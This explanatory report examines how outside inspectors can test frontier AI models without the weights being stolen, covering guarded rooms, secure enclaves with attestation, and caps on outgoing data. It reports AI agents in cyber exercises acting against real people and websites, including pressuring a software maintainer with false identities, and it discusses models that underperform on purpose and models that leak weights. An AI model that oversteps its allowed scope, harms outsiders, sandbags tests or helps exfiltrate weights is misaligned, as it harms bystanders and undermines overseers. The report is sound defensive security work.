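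A test that takes 20 working days in an ordinary office would take 25 days in the facility if productivity fell by 20%, 40 if it halved, and 200 if it fell by a factor of 10. A developer might wait an extra week, or perhaps an extra month, before releasing a model, but would be very unlikely to wait most of a year. The newspapers' experience suggests that the loss can be substantial in the first weeks, but their trouble came mainly from the computer system, so it doesn't show how much working behind a locked door would itself reduce productivity.

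### Weights have to run

An experienced programmer can learn a lot about a program by reading its source code, but a model's weights are a trillion numbers with no comments to explain them. Inspectors have to run the model to learn much about it, so the facility needs more computing power than one ordinary computer in a secure room.

Running the 2 TB example model takes about 30 data-centre chips, and some inspections need far more. A common method of fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and keeps around 16 bytes in memory for each one, instead of the 2 needed to store it. For 1 trillion parameters, that requires 16 TB of memory, or at least 200 chips, which would cost about $5 million. Lighter methods train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged, so they need little more memory than running the model. They would often be good enough, but an inspector worried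 about well-funded thieves may also want to try adjusting every parameter.

It's more practical to put a terminal in a meeting room and connect it to an isolated part of a data centre than to put 200 chips in the room. OpenAI used a similar arrangement when it connected its laptop to a separate computer that held the training data. With a remote data centre, the custodian has to protect the connection and the distant machines as well as the room. But academics could use such a facility to study models that they could never afford to run themselves, as Volkov and colleagues point out.

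The inspector also has to run her own programs. Waiting seven days for OpenAI to install a search tool is annoying but tolerable. But an inspector training a probe on a model's activations may rewrite her program a dozen times in an afternoon, and the custodian can't review every version without stopping her work. The custodian would do better to install the standard research tools in advance, let her write any program she likes inside the facility, and concentrate its checks on what leaves.

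| | Source code under the California order | OpenAI's training data | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Reading and searching | Searching several hundred terabytes of text | Running, probing and fine-tuning the model |
| Computer | One secured machine with no network | A laptop connected to a larger computer | A terminal connected to dozens or hundreds of chips |
| New software | No special provision | On request, seven days ahead | The inspector writes it as she works |
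| Who might get data out | The reviewer | The reviewer | The inspector or the model |

The inspector may also want AI systems to help her. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. A facility without internet access needs its own copy of a model for this. If the custodian supplies it, the inspector is relying on one of the company's products to examine another.

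In November 2026, OpenAI promised the evaluators at Apollo Research access to checkpoints and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In a pilot that summer, visiting researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that, CNA reports, "never left the premises".

### When the model under test acts

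The facility has to contain the model as well as the inspector, because a model under test may do a great deal, whereas source code on an isolated computer does nothing until somebody runs it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending them prompts as a user would. Testers now often run a model as an agent, giving it a goal and letting it take many steps towards it with tools such as a command line. In July 2026, models reached real targets on the internet during tests by two outside evaluators.

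*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the first case. AISI ran a hacking exercise for AI agents on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block such work. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

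Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 must therefore account for the other nine of the 10 runs in which these actions occurred. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so it took such actions in about one in five. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the actions were closely connected, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left for them online.

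AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, and nobody had told them what they could and couldn't do with it. Some versions of the task also contained mistakes that led the agents to believe they could succeed only by going out of bounds. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

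The delay in noticing the behaviour matters at least as much for the design of a facility. It began on 25 July, but AISI found it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped everything within about an hour of seeing the alert.

The second case involved Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber capabilities. Irregular had meant to isolate its exercises from the internet and told the models they had no access, but OpenAI (2026) reports that a setup error gave them access anyway. One fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data but hadn't finished checking.

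Irregular's mistake would have been easy to catch. Before each test, someone can try to reach the internet from the machine that will run the agent, and refuse to start if the attempt succeeds. AISI's case is harder because it chose to allow the connection, for a sensible reason. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

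OpenAI responded on 4 August by announcing a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify the riskier evaluations, agree on their scope, and decide on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI also said it would set expectations for isolating tests, handling credentials, monitoring, deciding when to stop, and reporting incidents. These are sensible subjects, but OpenAI had not yet set specific requirements for evaluators. It was also in a weak position to criticise others, since its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test in July.

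AISI is building finer controls on what its cyber exercises can reach. It is also building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff will no longer grant internet access by default and will have to justify it each time they grant it.

A facility that holds dangerous weights should be stricter than this and have no internet connection during most tests. At AISI, an open connection let agents bother strangers. In a room connected to the machines that store the weights, the weights could also leak through it. Reviewers in the court-ordered rooms can manage with tools installed beforehand, and a custodian could keep a local copy of the software that an agent is likely to need.

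Inspections would lose some realism, which matters for a few questions, such as how a model treats real people it meets online. Hurel and colleagues urge developers not to let security concerns interfere with safety-critical evaluation. An inspector could run the tests for those few questions separately, with the weights on other machines, the agent limited to a short list of sites, and a person watching who can stop it.

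## Inspection inside sealed hardware

A guarded room protects the custodian from the inspector but protects the inspector much less. She works on the custodian's computer, so the custodian could in principle read her test questions or run her program on a different model from the one it promised. Some processors can address this by setting up a secure enclave, an area whose contents the hardware shields from everyone outside it, including the machine's owner and the staff who run it. The custodian sends in the weights, the inspector sends in her test, and neither can read what the other has sent.

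Inspectors have good reasons to keep their test questions secret from developers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of the 31 models it tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises a worse possibility, that a developer could train a model to underperform, or to behave safely, on exactly the tasks in the test. Developers can agree by contract not to keep the questions, but inspectors then have to trust them to comply. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises work on inspector access for dealing mostly with developers' secrets and neglecting those of inspectors.

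### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a government institute wants to put 1,000 secret questions to the 2 TB example model without receiving the weights. The details vary between designs, but the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. **The parties agree on code.** The inspector writes her test program on a mock model that contains nothing secret. Both sides then read and approve the program, including the part that decides what comes out.
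2. **The enclave starts and measures what it loads.** The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, takes a hash of the next layer before starting it. The enclave also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside, can decrypt it.
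3. **The hardware signs an attestation.** This short document lists the hashes and includes the enclave's public key. The chip signs it using a secret that the manufacturer put there when making the chip.
4. **Each party checks the attestation and releases its key.** The manufacturer's certificates show whether the signature came from a genuine chip. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. It also looks for a random number that it sent beforehand, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. If everything matches, the custodian encrypts the 32-byte key to its weights with the enclave's public key and sends it in. The inspector does the same with the key to her questions.
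5. **The test runs.** The enclave decrypts the weights and the questions in its shielded memory and runs the agreed program.
6. **Only the agreed results leave.** These might be a single score or all 1,000 answers. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The computer still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but it now does so where the people operating it can't look.

The public key has to be part of the attestation. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pair a genuine attestation from a legitimate enclave with his own public key and decrypt whatever the parties sent. The custodian can also automate its side of the fourth step. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes key servers that release a decryption key only to an enclave with the right attestation.

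A matching hash is useful only if the parties know which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want every software layer above the chip's firmware to be public and reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds it from the source code gets exactly the same file and so the same hash. If an operator swaps in a different version, one honest person who rebuilds the software can expose the swap.

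### What each side can hide

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first practical trial with the UK's AISI and Anthropic, using an enclave on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and approve it together, so it used no secret material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and the test itself took 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), which also describes the trial, says only that the evaluation took under two hours. The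 inspector could see the model's architecture, which a company would not accept for a secret model.

A year later, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) described a prototype, built at the University of Cambridge, that hides the test program, as well as the questions, from the developer. The auditor shows them only to a regulator. To protect the developer, the program runs in a sandbox inside the enclave and produces a single combined result, which the enclave records in a public log with the hashes of the model and the test. The prototype used an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so again no secrets were at risk.

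In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model inside an enclave. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller models, and it ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. One evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. It used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that no model had processed before, drawn from a reserve held by the industry group MLCommons. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

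Google also wanted to hide some of the code that runs the model, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues offer a solution that works in principle. Even very secret AI code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, none of which sends data anywhere. The custodian can therefore black out parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts use only operations from an approved list. But Gemini used some of Google's own operations, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work for the project. As a result, the evaluators couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the list, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

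These three set-ups let an inspector ask questions, and the glass-box architecture would also let her look inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard interface through which her programs could obtain signals such as activations, but never the raw weights. Because someone can calculate weights from enough activations, the design also limits what leaves the enclave.

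Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, developed the design, following up the proposals by Tlaie and Farrell. It tested the idea with the enclave company Tinfoil on GLM-5.1, an open-weights model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say that the architecture lets an inspector record and steer activations, compute gradients with respect to the model's input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token. But according to *vLLM-Lens*, which describes the tool used in the test, that tool works only with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. According to the ICML paper, the hardware is ready, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

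### The cost in speed

*Attestable Audits* reports the largest slowdown, which comes mainly from the processor rather than the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues used a type of Amazon enclave that works only with ordinary processors, which run language models very slowly. Their system produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At those speeds, a test that needs 100,000 tokens of answers would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes.

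The same four processor cores produced 2.04 tokens a second without the enclave, so the enclave slowed them by only about 10%. It increased the cost much more, because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large and leave half its cores outside the enclave. The paper says its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip, but its prices suggest that this figure is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

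Those enclaves now exist, and in ordinary use they lose much less performance than that. Trask and colleagues put the loss at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post and didn't measure it in their own trial. In the glass-box test, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in normal operation and by 33.4% with the inspection tool attached.

McCann-Sayles and Verma traced most of the difference to the link between the main processor and the graphics chips. The chips run at full speed inside an enclave, but everything that crosses the link has to be encrypted. The main processor issues hundreds of instructions to generate each token. Normally the software records this sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token, so little crosses the link. The inspection tool has to copy out activations as each layer runs, which it can't do during a replay, so it turns the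 recording off and the instructions cross the link one at a time.

The tool is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds in normal operation, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. An inspector who wants activations from sealed hardware can therefore expect to wait about five times as long as an ordinary user, mostly because of the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma think that turning off the recording only for the layers under examination would recover some of the lost time.

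Newer chips may not reduce the slowdown. Phala, another company that works on enclaves, found that Nvidia's B300 lost between 13% and 22% of its speed on conventional language models and up to 25% on models divided into specialised sub-networks. The slowdown has grown because the chips keep getting faster while the encrypted link limits them. Both companies have an interest in reporting small losses, which makes these figures more believable. Tinfoil (2026) says it looked for public measurements on Nvidia's latest generation of chips and found none. Even a 25% loss only adds a day to a three-day run, and working in a locked room might reduce productivity much more than that.

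Model size could be a bigger obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, and GLM-5.1 on eight. Including working memory, the 2 TB example model would need 18 H200s, which would take three eight-chip machines. Trask and colleagues list spreading an enclave over many machines as future work. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about the model.

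| Trial | Hidden from the inspector | Hidden from the custodian | Model and hardware | Slowdown from the enclave | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined pilot | Weights, had they been secret | Questions, had they been secret | GPT-2 on one H100 | Not measured | Toy test, architecture visible |
| *Attestable Audits* | Weights | Questions and test program | Llama 3.1 8B, quantised, on ordinary processors | About 10%, at 2.2 times the cost | Very slow, small models only |
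| *Double Blind Evals* | Weights and some code | Questions and answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one H100 | Under 5%, quoted from Nvidia | Unchecked code, reliance on Google |
| Glass-box test | Raw weights | Test material | GLM-5.1 on eight H200s | 33.4% with the inspection tool | Interface unfinished, open model |

### What the parties still have to trust

An enclave's security depends on the company that made the chip. If the secrets in the chips leak, or the manufacturer vouches for a fake chip, someone can forge an attestation and collect both parties' keys. The chip's lowest layer of software is also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable because every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target one of them. They argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to conspire to read what is inside the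 enclave.

Their own trial fell short of this. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluators' questions. That is probably true of its staff and its normal systems, but Google might have been able to cheat without a chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up requires more trust in Google and plan to improve it.

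Running the same test on several makers' enclaves reduces dependence on any single manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the result can then be trusted as long as at least one enclave is sound, but that a flaw in any of them could leak the weights and the questions, because every enclave holds both. For a dangerous model, a single well-guarded machine is probably the better choice.

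The parties also have to trust the code. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the custodian keeps its code secret and supplies the expected hash itself, a match proves only that the custodian's chosen program is running. Imamura suggests having a second, public program examine the secret code inside an enclave and sign its findings. His prototype checks Python scripts for security flaws, a much simpler task than checking the software that runs a frontier model.

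He also notes that a developer could run many such checks and publish only the favourable ones. A custodian could do the same with models by putting ten checkpoints through a sealed test and showing the regulator only the attestation for the safest. Each attestation would be genuine, so the inspector has to specify in advance which model and which test she wants.

Public code can have mistakes too. Meta uses enclaves to let AI features process WhatsApp messages without giving its staff access to them, and it had outsiders audit the system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure (hash) all critical data and never to trust unmeasured data. Otherwise, an enclave can load a good program and then read a harmful setting from an unhashed file.

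The attestation identifies the file that went into the enclave, but customers may be using a different one. *Attestable Audits* addresses this by also serving customers from enclaves, which run only models whose hashes are in the public log.

### Published flaws and state attackers

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite three published attacks, from 2021, 2024 and 2025. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or patterns in the encrypted memory. Others interfere with the machine while it runs, and some require physical access to the hardware. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, and an attestation shows which firmware version a chip is running, so a custodian can refuse to send its key to a chip with outdated firmware.

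This is a good defence against publicly known flaws. But a state that discovers a new flaw can keep it secret, and it needs to succeed only once, because nobody can recall leaked weights. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly favours enclaves for weights that states would try to steal, but says the enclaves should resist physical attacks, generate and store the encryption key themselves, and run only code specified, audited and signed in advance. An ordinary rented machine may not meet all these conditions.

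*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a US research institute that is pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, describes a system for parties that don't trust each other's chips. Guards and inspectors make sure the devices are wired correctly, and the system never relies on hardware keys or tamper-evident seals alone. Secret data doesn't leave the monitored facility even in encrypted form, so nobody could send a dangerous model to an enclave in a commercial cloud.

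An enclave is therefore a second safeguard for such a model, and the machine should still be in a guarded building. If that building is the custodian's own data centre, the weights never leave. Someone who broke the enclave there could forge the inspector's results or steal her questions, but she could write new ones. If the machine belongs to the inspector or a cloud company, the same flaw could expose the weights. The glass-box design allows three arrangements that distribute trust differently. For the most dangerous models, the custodian's premises seem the best place. If the inspector fears that the custodian will tamper with the machine, outside guards or inspectors could watch it.

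### Following up a surprise

Pre-agreed code makes it hard to follow up surprises. An inspector in a guarded room who sees a strange answer can immediately ask another question, but in an enclave that runs only approved programs, she may have to write a new program and wait for the custodian to read it. At the pace of the 2024 trial, a dozen follow-ups would take more than five and a half hours with both organisations on the call. Approval would probably be slower with real secrets at stake, because lawyers and security staff would also want to review the code. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

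*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that reveals only the final result. This is excellent for secrecy, but an auditor who sees only a score may not notice that there is something to follow up. In *Attestable Audits*, the model got 51.4% of the questions right on a test of general knowledge, or 57.4% if one leaves out answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, so about one answer in ten must have been unreadable to the program. An auditor who received only the first figure would underestimate the model's knowledge. In the *AuditBench* experiments, a decisive clue was an odd piece of text in which the model invented users from Anthropic. A program that only counted harmful answers would have discarded that text.

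The Gemini trial avoided much of this by letting the answers leave the sealed hardware. AVERI decrypted them and its staff evaluated them, so a person could spot something odd and plan another run. But Google couldn't see what AVERI received. If a model could write working cyberattacks, an inspector might leave with one of them, and the custodian would have no way to check.

The glass-box interface is a compromise in which the parties would agree on a set of permitted operations instead of one fixed program. An inspector who saw something interesting in one layer could then record the next without asking for approval. The approved-list method for hidden code could have a similar benefit, because a custodian wouldn't need to read a new program line by line if the enclave could guarantee that the program used only harmless operations. Nobody has yet shown that either method would be flexible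 enough for a real investigation.

*Auditor in a box* goes further and proposes putting a trusted language model inside the sealed box. The model could read everything, investigate whatever looked suspicious, and report only what the parties had agreed to disclose, so nobody would have to specify every step beforehand. But both sides would have to trust the auditing model, and the model under test might write something that misleads it. The AI agent in *AuditBench* also failed to use good evidence, so for now such an auditor would probably miss leads that a skilled person would pursue.

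Fine-tuning suits an enclave surprisingly well. It was the most useful kind of deeper access in the sandbagging game, but none of the four trials included it. Tinfoil reports measuring the overhead of enclaves during further training of a large open model, so the hardware can do it. An inspector could bring her own training examples, fine-tune a temporary copy of the model and test the result, and the copy would disappear when the enclave shut down.

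Tests of agents are harder to run in a sealed enclave because somebody needs to watch them as they run, and people can't see what happens inside unless the agreed program sends information out. The parties would have to build the monitoring and the power to stop the test into that program. An enclave with no internet connection would, however, have prevented the kind of incident that AISI had in July.

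Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could by itself stop a model that tried to change its weights or its sandbox, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because many attestations record only what the enclave contained when it started. Imamura explains that detecting later changes takes additional software that keeps measuring files as the system uses them.

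For now, sealed hardware is best suited to tests that an inspector can write down in advance and repeat on each new model. An open-ended investigation still needs a person at a terminal in a guarded room, though the terminal could connect to an enclave that keeps her questions private.

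## Limits on what leaves the facility

Whether an inspector works in a guarded room or through an enclave, her findings have to leave the facility to be of use to anyone outside it. Data leaving a controlled environment is called egress, and a custodian can limit it per day and for the whole visit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain why this works in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB by any method, so the custodian doesn't have to guess how an attack will work. These limits protect large files very well, but they hardly protect files small enough to fit within them.

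### How long a theft would take

The time needed to remove a file is its size divided by the permitted rate. The 2 TB example model would take about 2.3 days to remove at 10 MB a second, and about 5.5 years at 1 GB a day. The compressed 0.5 TB version would take a quarter as long, or about 14 hours at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. The custodian should therefore base the cap on the compressed file and leave a wide margin. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can shrink well below the size at which companies normally run them.

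Whether a rate is safe depends on how soon somebody would notice the theft. The UK's AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing in July. At 10 MB a second, 2.6 TB can leave in three days, more than the whole model. At 1 GB a day, the loss would be 3 GB, or 0.6% of the compressed file.

At 1 GB a day, an inspector can take out 20 GB in a visit of 20 working days, or 4% of the compressed file. That is probably harmless, but 25 such visits add up to the full 0.5 TB. An attacker who had broken into the export system could use all 25 allowances, though the inspectors themselves are unlikely to conspire. The custodian should therefore keep one running total for each model across all inspectors.

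The cap also limits how many weights an inspector could work out from activations, even if a reviewer misses the danger in the file, because no calculation can produce more information than went into it. The cap doesn't protect every part of the model, though, since one square table of weights with 16,384 rows and columns takes up about 0.54 GB and would fit into a single day's allowance. This may be acceptable, because Casper and colleagues expect little harm from disclosing a small subset of the weights.

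The calculation is less reassuring if the thief already has a similar model. Rinberg and colleagues observe that two parties who share a model need to send each other only what the model wouldn't have produced by itself. Similar reasoning applies to weights. If a developer made a dangerous model by lightly fine-tuning a public one, the difference between the two might fit in a small file, and a cap designed to protect 0.5 TB of weights would do little to stop a thief from taking it.

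### What a cap costs the research

If the example model has 100 layers, and each layer passes on 16,384 values per token at 2 bytes per value, the activations for one token fill about 3.3 MB. About 610,000 tokens would produce as much data as the full 2 TB of weights, and an inspector could reach that total with 1,000 prompts of moderate length. If she had to study the raw activations outside the facility and could take out only 1 GB a day, she could cover about 305 tokens a day, less than a page of text.

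| Item | Approximate size | How many fit into 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One page of text (500 words) | 3 KB | 330,000 |
| One layer's activations for one token | 33 KB | 30,500 |
| A simple probe for one layer | 33 KB | 30,500 |
| Probabilities for 100,000 possible next tokens | 200 KB | 5,000 |
| All layers' activations for one token | 3.3 MB | 305 |
| The compressed weights | 0.5 TB | One five-hundredth of the file |

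She therefore has to do the calculations inside and take out only summaries. To train a probe on one layer, she might record 200,000 tokens, which produces 6.6 GB of activations. The finished probe needs roughly one number for each of the 16,384 values per token, so it is about 200,000 times smaller. Reporting only how often the probe was right takes a few bytes. Gradients also have to be summarised inside, because a gradient with respect to the weights contains one number per weight and is therefore as large as the model.

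With this way of working, the limit on exported data can be very small. An inspector might leave after 20 days with the scores from 10,000 questions, 50 probes, 1,000 one-page transcripts and 20 MB of charts and documents, which total about 25 MB. A cap of 100 MB for the whole visit would give her plenty of room and is only one five-thousandth of the size of the compressed file.

A company can't limit output nearly as strictly on the machines that serve its customers. If a million customers each receive ten pages a day, 30 GB leaves daily, and at that rate 0.5 TB of weights could be gone in 17 days. Rinberg and colleagues suggest compressing the text so that the company can lower the cap. Language models can shrink text such as Wikipedia articles to about a tenth of its size, while the common program gzip only shrinks it to about a third, and weights are generally harder to compress than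 text. At a tenth of the volume, sending out 0.5 TB would take about five and a half months. The inspection facility can still set a far lower cap, because it has only a handful of users and they don't need much output.

The remaining drawback for research is mostly inconvenience. After leaving the facility, the inspector may think of a better analysis and need the raw recordings. Activations for 100,000 tokens fill about 330 GB, a trivial amount for a data centre, so the custodian could keep the recordings inside until the inspection formally ends. The inspector could then return or send in a new program without repeating the experiment.

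### Controls at the exit

A cap enforced by software fails if an attacker takes over the software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that a network cable can carry only so much data, even if someone violates every security protocol. A facility could use this limit by making its only outgoing connection very slow. A line that carries 9,600 bits a second can move about 104 MB a day, so sending the compressed weights would take 13 years. But a slow cable doesn't stop someone from leaving with a storage drive in their pocket, so the guards still have to control what people carry out.

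*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limits on the rate and content of outgoing data, enforced formats, and a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which the server may send a message only in reply to an outside request. This rule would stop a program on the server, or the model itself, from sending data unprompted. A thief would then need an outside accomplice to send requests, and the custodian could check the identity of everyone allowed to send them.

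Query limits restrict how many questions an inspector may ask, because people can partly copy a model through its outputs. Hurel and colleagues list this risk separately from theft of the model itself. But a query limit can also cause an inspector to miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tries, an inspector limited to 10,000 questions would have only a 63% chance of seeing it. It would be better to let her ask as many questions as she likes inside the facility and limit the number of answers that leave.

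An approved format restricts what a result can look like. If the parties agree on a pass or fail for each of 1,000 questions, the whole result fits in 125 bytes. A format can also require rounding, because an inspector rarely needs a score to 15 decimal places and somebody could hide other data in the extra digits.

Someone has to read free text before it leaves the facility. At two minutes a page, reading the 1,000 transcripts in the example would take more than four working days. The byte cap would hardly restrict an honest inspector, but this review could delay her considerably. She could shorten the delay by taking out only 50 transcripts that illustrate her findings and leaving the rest inside, where others could check them later.

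It is harder to decide who should review what the inspector takes out. The custodian's staff know best which details would expose a secret design, but their employer may also want to keep bad news from getting out. OpenAI's agreement with the newspapers gave the company seven business days to object to an excerpt and left disputes to a judge. An inspection contract could similarly set a deadline, list the permitted grounds for objecting, which should not include embarrassment, and name a neutral person to decide. The custodian may ask for further cuts before publication, but the inspector will already have her findings.

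If the inspector's questions are also secret, the custodian can't read the transcripts without learning the questions. The parties can instead approve the computation before the test, as was done in the 2024 enclave trial. This works well for scores, but nobody can read transcripts in advance, so the parties would need an independent reviewer whom both trust.

The facility should log every file that leaves, including its hash, the time and the name of whoever approved it. The log is needed to keep the running total for each model and to investigate leaks, though it doesn't stop the first theft.

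### Anthropic's limits and the glass-box proposal

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. The limits restrict how fast data can flow out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits among more than 100 new security measures. Anthropic called them "experimental", whereas many of the other measures follow established practice.

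Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even a thief who had penetrated much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites the limits as an example of strong guarantees against theft, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Anthropic didn't publish the permitted rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It did report that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which is a benefit whatever the rate.

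A second measure controls who can access the weights. An employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get another person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An inspection facility could easily apply the same rules to exports.

Anthropic's standard for these protections excluded attacks by states that specifically target the company and by what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. An inspector who runs her own programs on a model has much the same access. A custodian that admits her therefore faces a risk that the standard left out, and would need tighter limits on her part of the system than on the rest of the company.

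The glass-box architecture is meant for such inspectors. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "governed egress pipeline that bounds extraction risk" and a formal threat model, which states the attacker's assumed abilities. A bound would improve on a general promise of security, because a custodian could decide in advance how much it was prepared to lose. Any limit based on counting data holds only if the system counts the data leaving by every route, including side effects such as timing, and if the parties have correctly judged how small a useful copy could be.

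McCann-Sayles and Verma say the GLM-5.1 trial also demonstrated the layer that governs access and exports, but they report measurements of speed, not of how much data an attacker could get past the controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a more general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

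### Knowledge doesn't need many bytes

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are large. A page of instructions for a weapon takes up only about 3 KB, so a limit of 1 GB a day would let out about 330,000 such pages. Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because any limit that allows a one-page summary of harmless findings also allows a page of weapon instructions. An inspector could also memorize the page, which the limit wouldn't prevent.

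An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues gives some idea of how little data useful help can require. A small model generated ten yes-or-no questions about each problem and a more capable model answered them, so the small model received only ten bits of help per problem. On easier sets of problems, it then solved 23% to 72% of those that it had previously failed but the stronger model could solve. On harder sets, it solved 7% to 38%.

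These figures overstate how much knowledge the ten bits carried. The 72% comes from a set with only 12 such problems, and the small model solved 67% of them when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19% alone and 23% with help. Most of the gain on the easier problems therefore came from the small model checking its own work. The stronger model also had access to the correct answers. Still, a recipient who already knows a lot may need very little information. Telling a skilled attacker which of two approaches works takes only one bit, and may save him months.

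The harm a remembered page could do depends on the subject. Anthropic consulted biosecurity experts and concluded that models add to the danger of biological and similar weapons mostly by helping with long processes over repeated interactions. Its safeguards therefore don't try to block single facts that are commonly available. On this view, a malicious inspector would gain much less from remembering one answer than from continued access to the model. But a short description of an unfixed software flaw may be enough for a competent attacker to exploit it.

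Anthropic has separate rules for hazardous knowledge and for securing model weights. Filters scan the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic then uses slower monitoring to look for content the filters missed. It can exempt organisations with legitimate reasons from some filters if it has an established relationship with them and has checked that they are genuine, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. It continues to monitor exempt organisations and can switch the filters back on.

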